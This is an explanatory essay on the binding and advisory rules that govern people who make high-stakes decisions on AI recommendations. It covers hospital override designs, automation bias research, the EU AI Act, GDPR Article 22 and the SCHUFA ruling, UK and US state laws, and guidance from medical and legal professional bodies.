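# Binding and advisory rules for high-stakes decisions made on AI recommendations

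## What kinds of rules govern decisions made on an AI's advice?

People in hospitals, courts, police stations, insurance offices and cockpits often make AI-assisted decisions, which are decisions a person formally makes after an AI system has produced a recommendation, a score or a classification. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has marked as suspicious, or a judge sets bail with a risk score in the file. A recommendation is output that points to an action, and a risk score counts as one when somebody has tied it to an action ("detain above seven"). A person who departs from the recommendation overrides it. Laws, professional codes and workplace protocols increasingly govern how people use such output, and these rules differ much more than the usual phrase "human oversight" suggests.

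Lawyers often call the person who decides the "human in the loop". *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines this as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. The definition is deliberately minimal. It doesn't require the person to be effective, so it covers both a doctor who is free to ignore a diagnostic tool and a clerk who stamps whatever appears on the screen. Crootof, Kaminski and Price adopt it because lawmakers tend to think this way, but they also believe it misleads lawmakers because it draws attention away from the people who designed the system, chose its data and decided where to use it.

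### Two meanings of "binding"

Someone who asks whether a rule about AI advice is binding may be asking how much the rule leaves to the person's judgment or what happens to a person who ignores it. A rule can leave no room for judgment and still carry no penalty for ignoring it, so treating these as the same question causes a good deal of confusion.

Rules differ in what they require of the person making the decision. A duty to consult requires only that the person look at the system's output before deciding. A duty to follow requires the person to act on the recommendation, either always or unless a stated exception applies. Pilots have long worked under such a duty with collision-avoidance warnings, an older technology than modern AI. A duty to check requires the person to form an independent judgment, or obtain independent evidence, before acting on the recommendation. Someone can consult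 a system and then disregard it, or follow it without understanding it. Of the three duties, only the duty to check requires extra work from someone who already agrees with the recommendation.

A rule is binding if someone can enforce a consequence for breaking it, such as a penalty, an invalid decision or a blocked action. Otherwise it is advisory. Statutes and court orders are usually binding. So are licence conditions, because a regulator can withdraw the licence. A professional code is binding if the profession can discipline its members under it, and an employer's policy is binding if the employer punishes breaches or builds the policy into the software. Guidelines are normally advisory, though a court may consult them when deciding whether a professional was negligent.

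These labels are only a rough guide to how binding a rule is. A statute with no sanction or remedy is advisory, however strongly it is worded, and a software block installed by a hospital's own managers is binding even if no law requires it. Crootof and colleagues count as "law" legislation, treaties, agency guidance that people treat as quasi-binding, and the recommendations of respected bodies such as the International Committee of the Red Cross. This definition is sensible for a survey of everything that shapes behaviour, but it doesn't help show whether binding rules work better than advisory ones, because it groups the two together.

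German and Spanish public administration illustrate the difference between binding and advisory rules, though the rules concern decisions made without a human. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, describes a German statute that allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if another legal provision authorises it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of assessment. Spain's statute on automated administration does not mention discretion. The Spanish government addressed this gap in a Digital Rights Charter, which calls for statutory authorisation and safeguards before an authority automates discretionary decisions. The charter is phrased as a requirement, but it is soft law and therefore not legally binding.

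A binding law can act as either a reminder or a barrier for doctors, depending on how hospitals implement it. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports on interviews with hospital administrators and prescribers about a state law that caps opioid prescriptions. The article lists four tools that hospitals use for such limits: alerts that prescribers can ignore, pop-ups they can close without making a decision, prompts they must answer before continuing, and order forms pre-filled with a three-, five- or seven-day supply of opioids. These findings are not evidence about modern AI.

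### From an open tab to a blocked order

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that uses patients' records to estimate their risk of serious bleeding. A doctor wants to give the full dose of a blood thinner to a 71-year-old man with a clot in his lung. The system rates his bleeding risk as high and recommends half the dose. She still prefers the full dose because she judges the clot to be the greater danger.

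Under the weakest rule, the clinician *may consult* the system. Its estimate is in a tab on the patient's chart, but she can order the full dose without opening the tab, and nobody will ask whether she looked.

If she *must consult* it, the estimate opens over the order form and she has to acknowledge it. She may then order the full dose exactly as before. What the hospital gains is a record of a click, which is thin evidence of thought. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites one large health system in which pop-ups demanding a response fired 53,106 times a month for inpatients and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That comes to just under five seconds each. (These were alerts in electronic records generally, and the figure tells us nothing specific about AI.)

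Instead of letting the clinician override a recommendation with one click, a hospital can require her to *give reasons for an override*. She can still order the full dose, but she must first type her reason for departing from the recommended half dose or pick one from a menu. In one version, called a presumptive default, the form arrives with the half dose already filled in, and that dose takes effect unless she records a reason for changing it. She needs a good reason only if someone reads what she records.

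When an override *needs a second person's approval*, she no longer makes the final decision. She has to call the pharmacist or a blood specialist and may give the full dose only if that colleague agrees, though she can at least argue her case.

Under a binding rule, the prescriber cannot override the AI's recommendation against the full dose, because the order form will not accept that dose. She may prescribe half, choose another drug, or ask the hospital to change the rule, though a change would come too late for tonight's patient. Some hospitals have gone further with older, non-AI ordering systems and removed the option from the menu. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* found three studies of this kind and categorized them separately as "restriction of choice". Blocking an order can also delay treatment. *The Effect of Computerized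 Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of the same older generation of tools, points to a near "hard stop" alert that led to clinically important delays.

Papers use "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently, which affects how their evidence should be read. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop is an alert that requires the doctor to give a reason. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a soft stop usually requires only an acknowledgement, and a hard stop may let the doctor continue after calling a pharmacist or specialist. The North Carolina article calls any prompt that a prescriber must answer a hard stop, which, on its wording, includes a yes-or-no box. The most useful definition of a hard stop is the broad one, a software block that prevents the person from proceeding until a condition is met.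 Readers still need to know what the condition was in each study, because a hard stop reported to have changed prescribing may have been a tick-box or a flat prohibition.

Every step beyond acknowledgement also puts all the effort on the doctor who disagrees. If she had accepted the half dose without thinking, she would never have faced the demand for reasons, the pharmacist or the block. Those steps enforce a duty to follow the recommendation, with exceptions that narrow at each step. To enforce a duty to check it, a hospital would need something different, such as a form that accepts neither dose until the doctor enters the kidney result she read herself.

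### Rules and standards

The hospital must also decide how precisely to write its policy. It could require a written reason for "any dose more than 20% above the recommendation". It could instead tell doctors to "give the recommendation appropriate weight". Legal theorists call the precise version a rule and the open one a standard. (Elsewhere "rule" serves as the general word for both.)

In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, whereas a judge or other adjudicator sets a standard's content afterwards, when applying it to what they did. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards tend to take more work to use, both for the person deciding what to do and for the adjudicator. If the 20% policy takes 200 hours longer to draft and saves six minutes each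 time it is used, the extra drafting time is recovered after 2,000 cases. A busy hospital would reach that number quickly, but a court facing a novel dispute once a decade never would. Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to them, their conduct is more likely to reflect its content than that of a standard nobody has yet filled in. He also treats complexity as separate from timing, since a rule written in advance may be a single cut-off or a long table of doses by age, weight and kidney function.

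Precise rules give the wrong answer in some cases. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes rules as entrenched generalisations. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, stands in for responsible driving. It is over-inclusive because it bars some responsible fifteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it admits some reckless adults. For Schauer, such a generalisation is a rule if it still counts as a reason for decision in the cases where it gives the wrong answer. If the decision-maker may set it aside whenever following it would not serve its purpose, it is only a rule of thumb. Schauer also describes a continuum between a police officer who may ticket all and only those driving above 55 miles per hour, and so is applying a rule, and one who is told to "ensure safe driving" and has to work out for herself what that means.

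A duty to follow AI advice has the same problem, even though the bleeding estimate is about this patient and doesn't come from a crude age cut-off. The duty is itself an entrenched generalisation, roughly that the system estimates bleeding risk more accurately than the doctor does. That may be true on average, but the duty is over-inclusive whenever the system is wrong and the doctor knows it. It is under-inclusive when the system misses a dangerous order, because then there is no recommendation to follow.

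A rule's precision also doesn't depend on whether the rule is binding. A statute can set a standard as vague as "meaningful review", while a guideline that nobody enforces can specify a dose to the milligram.

### Trusting too much and too little

How much damage a misfiring duty does depends on how people already treat machine advice, and they trust it both too much and too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) follows earlier researchers in dividing it into errors of commission, where someone acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because no alert came. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of algorithmic advice in favour of one's own judgment, even with evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. The paper's example of aversion is the USS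 Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Their own experiment measured both errors. Respondents classified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from what they took to be an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials. The comparison group, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, erred less often. Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than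 when they described it as still in training (4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this. Experience with AI could also explain it, since people had more practice with AI by 2025, when the cadets took the survey, than in 2022, when the public did.

Professional experience does not remove automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The system was a simulation with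 a high error rate, so these figures don't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice, but they do show that a bad suggestion can greatly reduce an expert's accuracy. Good performance by the machine does not remove the bias either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

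A duty to follow the machine's advice would have helped the crew of the Vincennes but made the radiologists' decisions worse. A duty to check the advice is meant to prevent the radiologists' mistake, though it may do little for someone who checks and still distrusts the machine. Rule-makers therefore need some idea of which error is more common in their setting.

### Laws that bring a person in or push one out

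Many laws impose none of the three duties and affect only whether a person takes part in the decision. Crootof and colleagues sort these laws by that effect.

Some laws require a human to take part in decisions made on an AI's advice. Colorado requires "meaningful human review" when a state agency uses facial recognition for decisions with legal effects, and it defines the reviewers as trained people with authority to alter the decision. The legal scholar Ben Green has counted more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms, and a draft of the EU AI Act also prescribed human oversight. Older laws can have the same effect unintentionally. For example, only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so when a system recommends a drug, one of them must still prescribe it.

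Other laws encourage human involvement by attaching legal advantages to it. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, American software that supports a health professional's decision can avoid regulation as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. When Duke University built a system to warn of sepsis, its team worked with regulators to make sure the system qualified. Liability can also encourage human involvement, since a developer may prefer that a doctor take the blame. Procedural law can have the same effect. Teachers in Houston successfully challenged the use of an opaque scoring algorithm in their evaluations, and such challenges are harder to bring when a human makes the decision.

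Law can also discourage human involvement, often by not requiring it. No rule requires a person to approve each high-frequency stock trade, so firms leave people out to trade faster. Duties to maximise shareholders' returns add to the pressure. Malpractice law might also discourage human involvement if deferring to a better-performing system became the standard of care, the conduct that courts expect of a reasonably competent professional. Crootof and colleagues allow for a fourth class, laws that prohibit human involvement, but they knew of none in 2023.

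The classification is useful because it covers laws that were not written with AI in mind. It does not specify what the person must do once present, and its creators consider the same omission the central defect of the laws themselves. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Regulators assume that adding a human to a machine yields the strengths of both, but the combination can also create new failures, such as automation bias. In one of their examples, the US road-safety regulator found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had returned control to the driver less than one second before impact.

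## What do laws now require of the person who decides?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price complained that lawmakers involve a person in the decision without specifying what that person must do. Newer statutes are more specific, but they differ by a word or two ("solely", "partly", "retains the ability"), and those words determine who is in breach when review becomes a formality. Most of the duties fall on an organisation, and the person who formally decides often has no duty under the statute.

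One case helps to compare these laws. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer approves 300 AI recommendations to refuse something, which is a loan in the European examples and a medical treatment in most of the American ones. Without breaks, she has an average of 96 seconds for each. She is trained and free to reject any recommendation, but she almost never does. Anyone trying to show that the machine was making the decisions would start with her pace, though it wouldn't be proof, since some files take only a minute to read.

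### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk by serving a purpose listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring or asylum, or by being part of a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a medical device. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

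The Act splits responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a bank or police force, which uses it. Article 14 is mainly about the provider. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it. It must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law had named a cognitive bias.

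Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to do everything on that list but doesn't oblige the overseer to do any of it, so it creates no general duty to check. A provider that supplies a clear display, an accurate manual and a working override button has done much of what the article requires, and the bank's reviewer can then handle 300 recommendations a day without overriding any.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is a fairly precise duty to check, but it has two gaps. It applies only when the system reports a match, so nobody has to check whether the system missed a wanted person. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of the technology,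 are also exempt wherever the duty would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. When an Annex III system helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people. Police who run face recognition on recorded footage also may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output", though an officer who looks briefly at the photograph and agrees has arguably complied.

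A bank whose reviewer approves 300 refusals a day could be in breach of Article 26 once it applies. The best argument against the bank rests on the words "necessary support", because a person with 96 seconds per file may have the competence and the authority but lack the time. Article 26 binds the deployer, which is the bank, so the reviewer herself would not be in breach. A national market surveillance authority would bring the case. The Act caps fines for such a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and mid-sized firms, whichever is lower).

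Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the EU AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, although the deployer controls several of its causes, including workload. They argue that the deployer's duty to supply competent and supported overseers should cover automation bias too. This reading is plausible, though the Act doesn't state it. They also argue that a warning in the manual isn't enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

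Even on their reading, a single decision can't show that a reviewer relied too much on the machine. An authority would need many decisions and probably an expert witness, who might check the time stamps for signs of inattention. The reviewer who approves 300 cases a day would be unusually easy to investigate, because six months of her work comes to about 39,000 approvals.

Another problem is knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a hiring example in which a provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the best-performing group's. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise. A human overseer may look at the seven files and still judge the outcome fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's threshold. No one can tell from the numbers alone whether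 she exercised judgment or deferred to the system.

### The 2026 delay

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems on the Annex III list from 2 December 2027, and to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

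The Act applies to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A private bank could buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and stay outside Articles 14 and 26 as long as the design doesn't change significantly. How much this matters depends on how often providers redesign their products and what counts as "significant". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

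The same regulation softened a duty that was already in force. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support" its development, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. This makes the duty much harder to enforce, because a bank whose reviewer doesn't understand her system can now answer that it offered a course.

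### Scores that decide: GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

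For years the obvious way around Article 22 was to have a human make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this workaround in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit-scoring company involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

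The Court found that a score could meet all three conditions of Article 22. It held that the word "decision" was broad enough to include the calculation of a score, and a computed score plainly rested solely on automated processing. The decision also had to affect the person significantly, and here the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Under the ruling, the score is itself the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

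The Court explained that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the scoring company, SCHUFA, could escape Article 22 by calling its work preparatory. The applicant would then have nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't have the information. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies whether or not the individual invokes it.

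If the 300-a-day reviewer's bank buys its scores from an outside agency, her near-total agreement with them is evidence against the agency, because it shows how strongly the bank draws on them. The agency then needs one of the exceptions, however conscientious she is.

The SCHUFA judgment concerned three parties and doesn't directly decide the case of a bank that runs its own system. Laux and Ruschemeier read it broadly, as a test of whether the automated result was decisive for the final decision, even where a person had full power to decide otherwise. On that reading, a bank could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. I think the Court's worry about circumvention supports their reading, but a bank could fairly reply that the Court was filling a gap that arises only when the scorer and the lender are different companies.

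Even if the bank lost that argument, the refusals could still be lawful under the contract exception, but the bank would then owe each applicant human intervention and a chance to contest the result. If it offers neither, then again the bank is in breach, not the reviewer. A data protection authority can act without a complaint and can fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. Applicants can also go to court.

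People affected by a decision are also entitled to an explanation. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* summarises a February 2025 ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which the Court held that an organisation must describe the procedure it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how.

Article 22 may change. The Commission has proposed rewriting it as a list of the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that an official opinion on the proposal called for keeping the prohibition in principle. A draft compromise among the member states in early 2026 appeared to drop the rewrite, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital rights group that welcomed the move. The Commission's proposal is separate from the regulation that delayed the AI Act.

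### The British test: meaningful involvement

Britain inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful involvement. The law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relied on automated profiling.

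But the Act also changed the consequences of failing the test. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime with safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now automate many significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old prohibition still applies to decisions that involve especially sensitive data. The law firm Freshfields points out that this includes health data.

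The same kind of review can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on what the files contain. If a bank's reviewer handles so many loan refusals, say 300 a day, that she has no meaningful involvement in them, the bank may continue only if it has the safeguards in place. It probably doesn't, because it believed a human was deciding. If she reviews files containing diagnoses for a health insurer, the stricter rule applies and the insurer needs one of the narrow exceptions. In both cases the organisation is responsible for any breach, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, can fine it.

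The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the consultation would close on 29 May and that a final version was expected in summer. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, involvement must be active and genuine, and the person must have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. The reviewer has that authority and acts in time, but the statute doesn't make clear whether 96 seconds of agreement is "active and genuine". Ministers could settle this, since the Act lets them specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

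Organisations also seem to find the test difficult. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that they implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. The regulator also engaged with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment and found that they often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*.

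### Four American formulas

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. States have legislated instead, and much of their legislation covers health insurance, where a doctor or nurse reviews whether the insurer will pay for a treatment. The requirements take four forms, three in laws for insurers and one in a California bill for health care facilities.

| Formula | Law or bill | Who owes the duty | Main enforcer |
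|---|---|---|---|
| AI may not be the sole basis | Washington SB 5395 | Health insurer | State insurance commissioner |
| A licensed physician must exercise independent judgment | Arizona HB 2175, California SB 1120 | Insurer and its medical reviewers | State insurance and health plan regulators |
| AI may not decide "wholly or partly" | Texas SB 815 | Company that reviews treatment requests | Texas Department of Insurance |
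| The institution must take reasonable steps to preserve judgment | California AB 1979 (bill, July 2026 version) | Hospital, clinic or physician's office | Professional licensing boards |

The "sole basis" formula is the easiest to satisfy. Taken by itself, it requires only that something besides the AI's output contributed to the refusal. An insurer whose reviewer approves 300 refusals a day can point to the patient's chart, which was open on her screen, and the commissioner would have to show that she didn't use it. The formula is effective against an insurer that issues refusals without any human involvement, but much less so against one that employs a reviewer and rushes her.

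Arizona's law is closer to a duty to check. The insurer's medical director must individually review any refusal based on medical necessity, must exercise independent medical judgment, and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Unusually, these duties fall on the person who decides. A medical director who approved 300 refusals a day on an AI system's advice would breach them, and the insurer would have to answer to the state regulator.

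California's SB 1120 has much the same effect by different means. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide that a treatment isn't medically necessary, and that person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. This list is more useful to an inspector than the phrase "independent judgment", because an inspector can't observe judgment but can check an audit log to see whether the reviewer opened the history. If the reviewer wasn't licensed, the insurer would be in breach from the first refusal, however long she spent on each case.

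Texas has the strictest wording. A company that reviews treatment requests may not use an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". If a system's recommendation to refuse contributes to the refusal, the company is arguably in breach, however slowly and carefully the reviewer reads the case. The company's best defence is that the system only informed a human's decision, but this is weakened by the statute's definition of an automated system, which includes one that suggests or recommends. The insurance department can audit a company's use of such systems at any time. Companies may still use them for administrative support and fraud detection.

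All three rules restrict refusals but not approvals, so an insurer may let software approve every request it receives. That seems sensible when the danger is that patients go without care, but it means these laws do nothing about automation bias toward approval.

The state laws also do not cover many patients. ERISA, an older federal law on employee benefits, generally keeps state insurance rules from applying to health plans that employers fund themselves, and those plans cover most American workers who get insurance through their jobs. For a reviewer handling requests under such a plan, it may make no difference whether state law says "solely" or "partly."

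### The narrowing of California's AB 1979

AB 1979 covers care itself rather than payment for it. It was still a bill in August 2026, when two state licensing boards analysed the version of 2 July. The rule it proposed changed considerably between versions over four months, though its subject stayed the same.

The bill originally prohibited hospitals, clinics and physicians' offices from using AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by a licensed professional, according to the summary of the 19 March 2026 version in the California Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). It exempted documentation and messages that involved no such judgment. The California Nurses Association, a union, sponsored the bill, and its fact sheet, *A.B. 1979* (2026), presented it as a way to keep licensed professionals in charge of decisions about patients.

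Hospitals objected that almost everything in medicine involves professional judgment. The California Hospital Association warned in a letter to the committee that the ban would cover early sepsis alerts and the software that summarises patients' records, much of it already built into electronic record systems. This seems to be a correct reading of the text, because a sepsis alert uses AI for an activity that requires a nurse's judgment, even if she is free to ignore it.

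By 9 April the ban covered only tasks that "replace" professional judgment, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). An alert that prompts a nurse to look at a patient doesn't obviously replace the nurse's judgment, so this wording left many of the tools that hospitals were worried about outside the ban.

Two weeks later the bill had changed from a ban on certain uses into a rule about how people decide. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026) describes the version of 23 April, which required the institution to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on the output of a decision support system, and that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output. This version combined Washington's formula with Arizona's.

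The 2 July version is weaker still. The institution must "take reasonable steps to ensure" that the professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment", according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The bill digest published by CalMatters describes a separate clause that bars institutions from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people.

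These edits change whether a hospital complies when one of its nurses approves 300 AI-suggested triage levels a day. Under the March text, the hospital is in breach because it uses the tool at all. Under the late April text, it is in breach if she doesn't actually exercise judgment, whatever the reason. Under the July text, compliance depends on the hospital's own conduct. If managers set a quota of 300, they have probably taken away her ability to judge, which would put the hospital in breach. If they gave her ample time and wrote a sound policy, and she rushed through the approvals anyway, the hospital has very likely complied. The hospital must now give her the opportunity to exercise judgment, but need not ensure that she does, which is roughly the position of Article 14 of the AI Act.

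The weaker wording has some merit. A hospital can control staffing, training and software, but not what a nurse is thinking, and a duty to guarantee that would have been hard to meet honestly. But under the bill, nobody would be clearly responsible when a professional has the time to check and doesn't. Enforcement is also fairly modest. According to the CalMatters digest, the bill places violations by physicians under the state's medical boards and allows the relevant licensing board to seek an injunction or restraining order.

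### Employment, Colorado and the federal government

The "sole basis" formula has also spread to the workplace. California's SB 947, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2026, targets employers who discipline or dismiss workers solely on the output of an automated system. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed McNerney's earlier bill on the subject, SB 7, in October 2025. SB 947 raises the same difficulty as in Washington. If a manager who confirms 300 automated warnings a day glances at a worker's file, the employer could argue that the decision wasn't based solely on the software's output.

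Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was broader. It covered AI that played a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It required that people be able to appeal an adverse decision, with human review if technically feasible. Because this review comes after the decision, the first reviewer's pace matters less than whether anyone reads the appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and the state then moved to replace it with a narrower one.

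The federal government has meanwhile tried to block such laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order singled out Colorado's. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so an insurer in Texas or Arizona must still obey the state rule until Congress or a court overrides it.

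## What do professional bodies and courts require, and when do their norms bind?

Medical boards, bar associations and courts hold the individual doctor, lawyer or judge responsible whatever tool that person used, whereas most of the new statutes address organisations. Much of what these bodies publish is formally advisory, but some of it is enforceable because it restates a duty whose breach a court or licensing board could already punish. The wording does not reliably show which parts are enforceable.

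### Doctors, lawyers and judges

In the United States, state medical boards license doctors and can revoke their licences. Their umbrella body, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), has no such power, so its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) is only guidance. According to an analysis on JD Supra, doctors should still take it seriously because the federation represents 71 boards and the committee responsible for the text included people from nine of them.

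The guidance does not require doctors to consult AI, but they "may consider" it as a decision-support tool. Once a doctor has used a system, she can't ignore the result, and her records must show what she did with it. If she follows the recommendation, she should "be prepared to provide a rationale", and without one she may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from it, she should "document the rationale". She violates her professional duties if she fails to apply human judgment to any output. This amounts to a duty to check, but the guidance doesn't set a measure of how much judgment is enough.

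As with a hospital's override form, the doctor who disagrees has to do the extra work. FSMB adds that her reason should generally be that following the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care. This test is surprisingly demanding. The doctor in the earlier example wants to give a full dose of blood thinner when the system recommends half. A competent doctor might reasonably choose either dose, so, read literally, the guidance doesn't accept her preference for the full dose as a good enough reason. It then works as a mild duty to follow the recommendation. FSMB probably didn't intend this, because it describes AI as assisting clinical reasoning, not replacing it. But a doctor who is worried about her licence could still read it that way and decide that it is safest not to open the tool at all.

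The American Medical Association, a membership body that does not issue licenses, commented on the draft. AMA (2024) called the responsible and transparent design, development and deployment of such tools a key priority, which is mostly a demand on developers and hospitals.

The main text for American lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association (ABA) issued in 2024. The ABA's model rules of conduct bind lawyers only where a state has adopted its own version. The legal data company Vaquill quotes two of the opinion's central passages: managing lawyers "must establish clear policies" on the use of generative AI, and the amount of verification a lawyer owes "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". This is again a duty to check, written as a standard rather than a precise rule.

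In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results "by reference to authoritative sources" before using them to advise a client or address a court. The court's examples of such sources include the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the official law reports, so checking the results with a second chatbot would not comply.

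Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which covers England and Wales, information from an AI tool "must be checked before it is used or relied upon", and judges "must always read the underlying documents". The second requirement matters more, because a summary can omit a crucial witness even if every sentence in it is accurate, and checking those sentences would not reveal the omission. Judges don't generally have to disclose that they used AI. The guidance attaches no penalty to ignoring it, so it is advisory despite the word "must". In guidelines of November 2024, the Supreme Court of New South Wales told judges not to use generative AI to formulate their reasons or to analyse evidence, a ban that avoids the question of how much checking is enough.

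None of these bodies tells its members that they have to consult AI, and none openly tells them to follow it.

### How advice becomes enforceable

A medical board can't discipline a doctor just for breaching FSMB's guidance. It can discipline her for substandard care or inadequate records, and it may well use the guidance to decide what counts as either. Inadequate records are the easier ground for discipline. FSMB reports that they were the basis for 6% of all board disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019. A doctor who doesn't note why she overrode an AI recommendation therefore risks discipline on a ground that boards were using long before they dealt with AI.

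State medical boards may soon have firmer guidance to adopt. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards argued that regulating specific applications of AI would be ineffective because the technology moves faster than regulators. It has since set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for state boards, with particular emphasis on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). Companies are now testing such tools in diagnosis and prescribing, which probably explains the federation's change of position.

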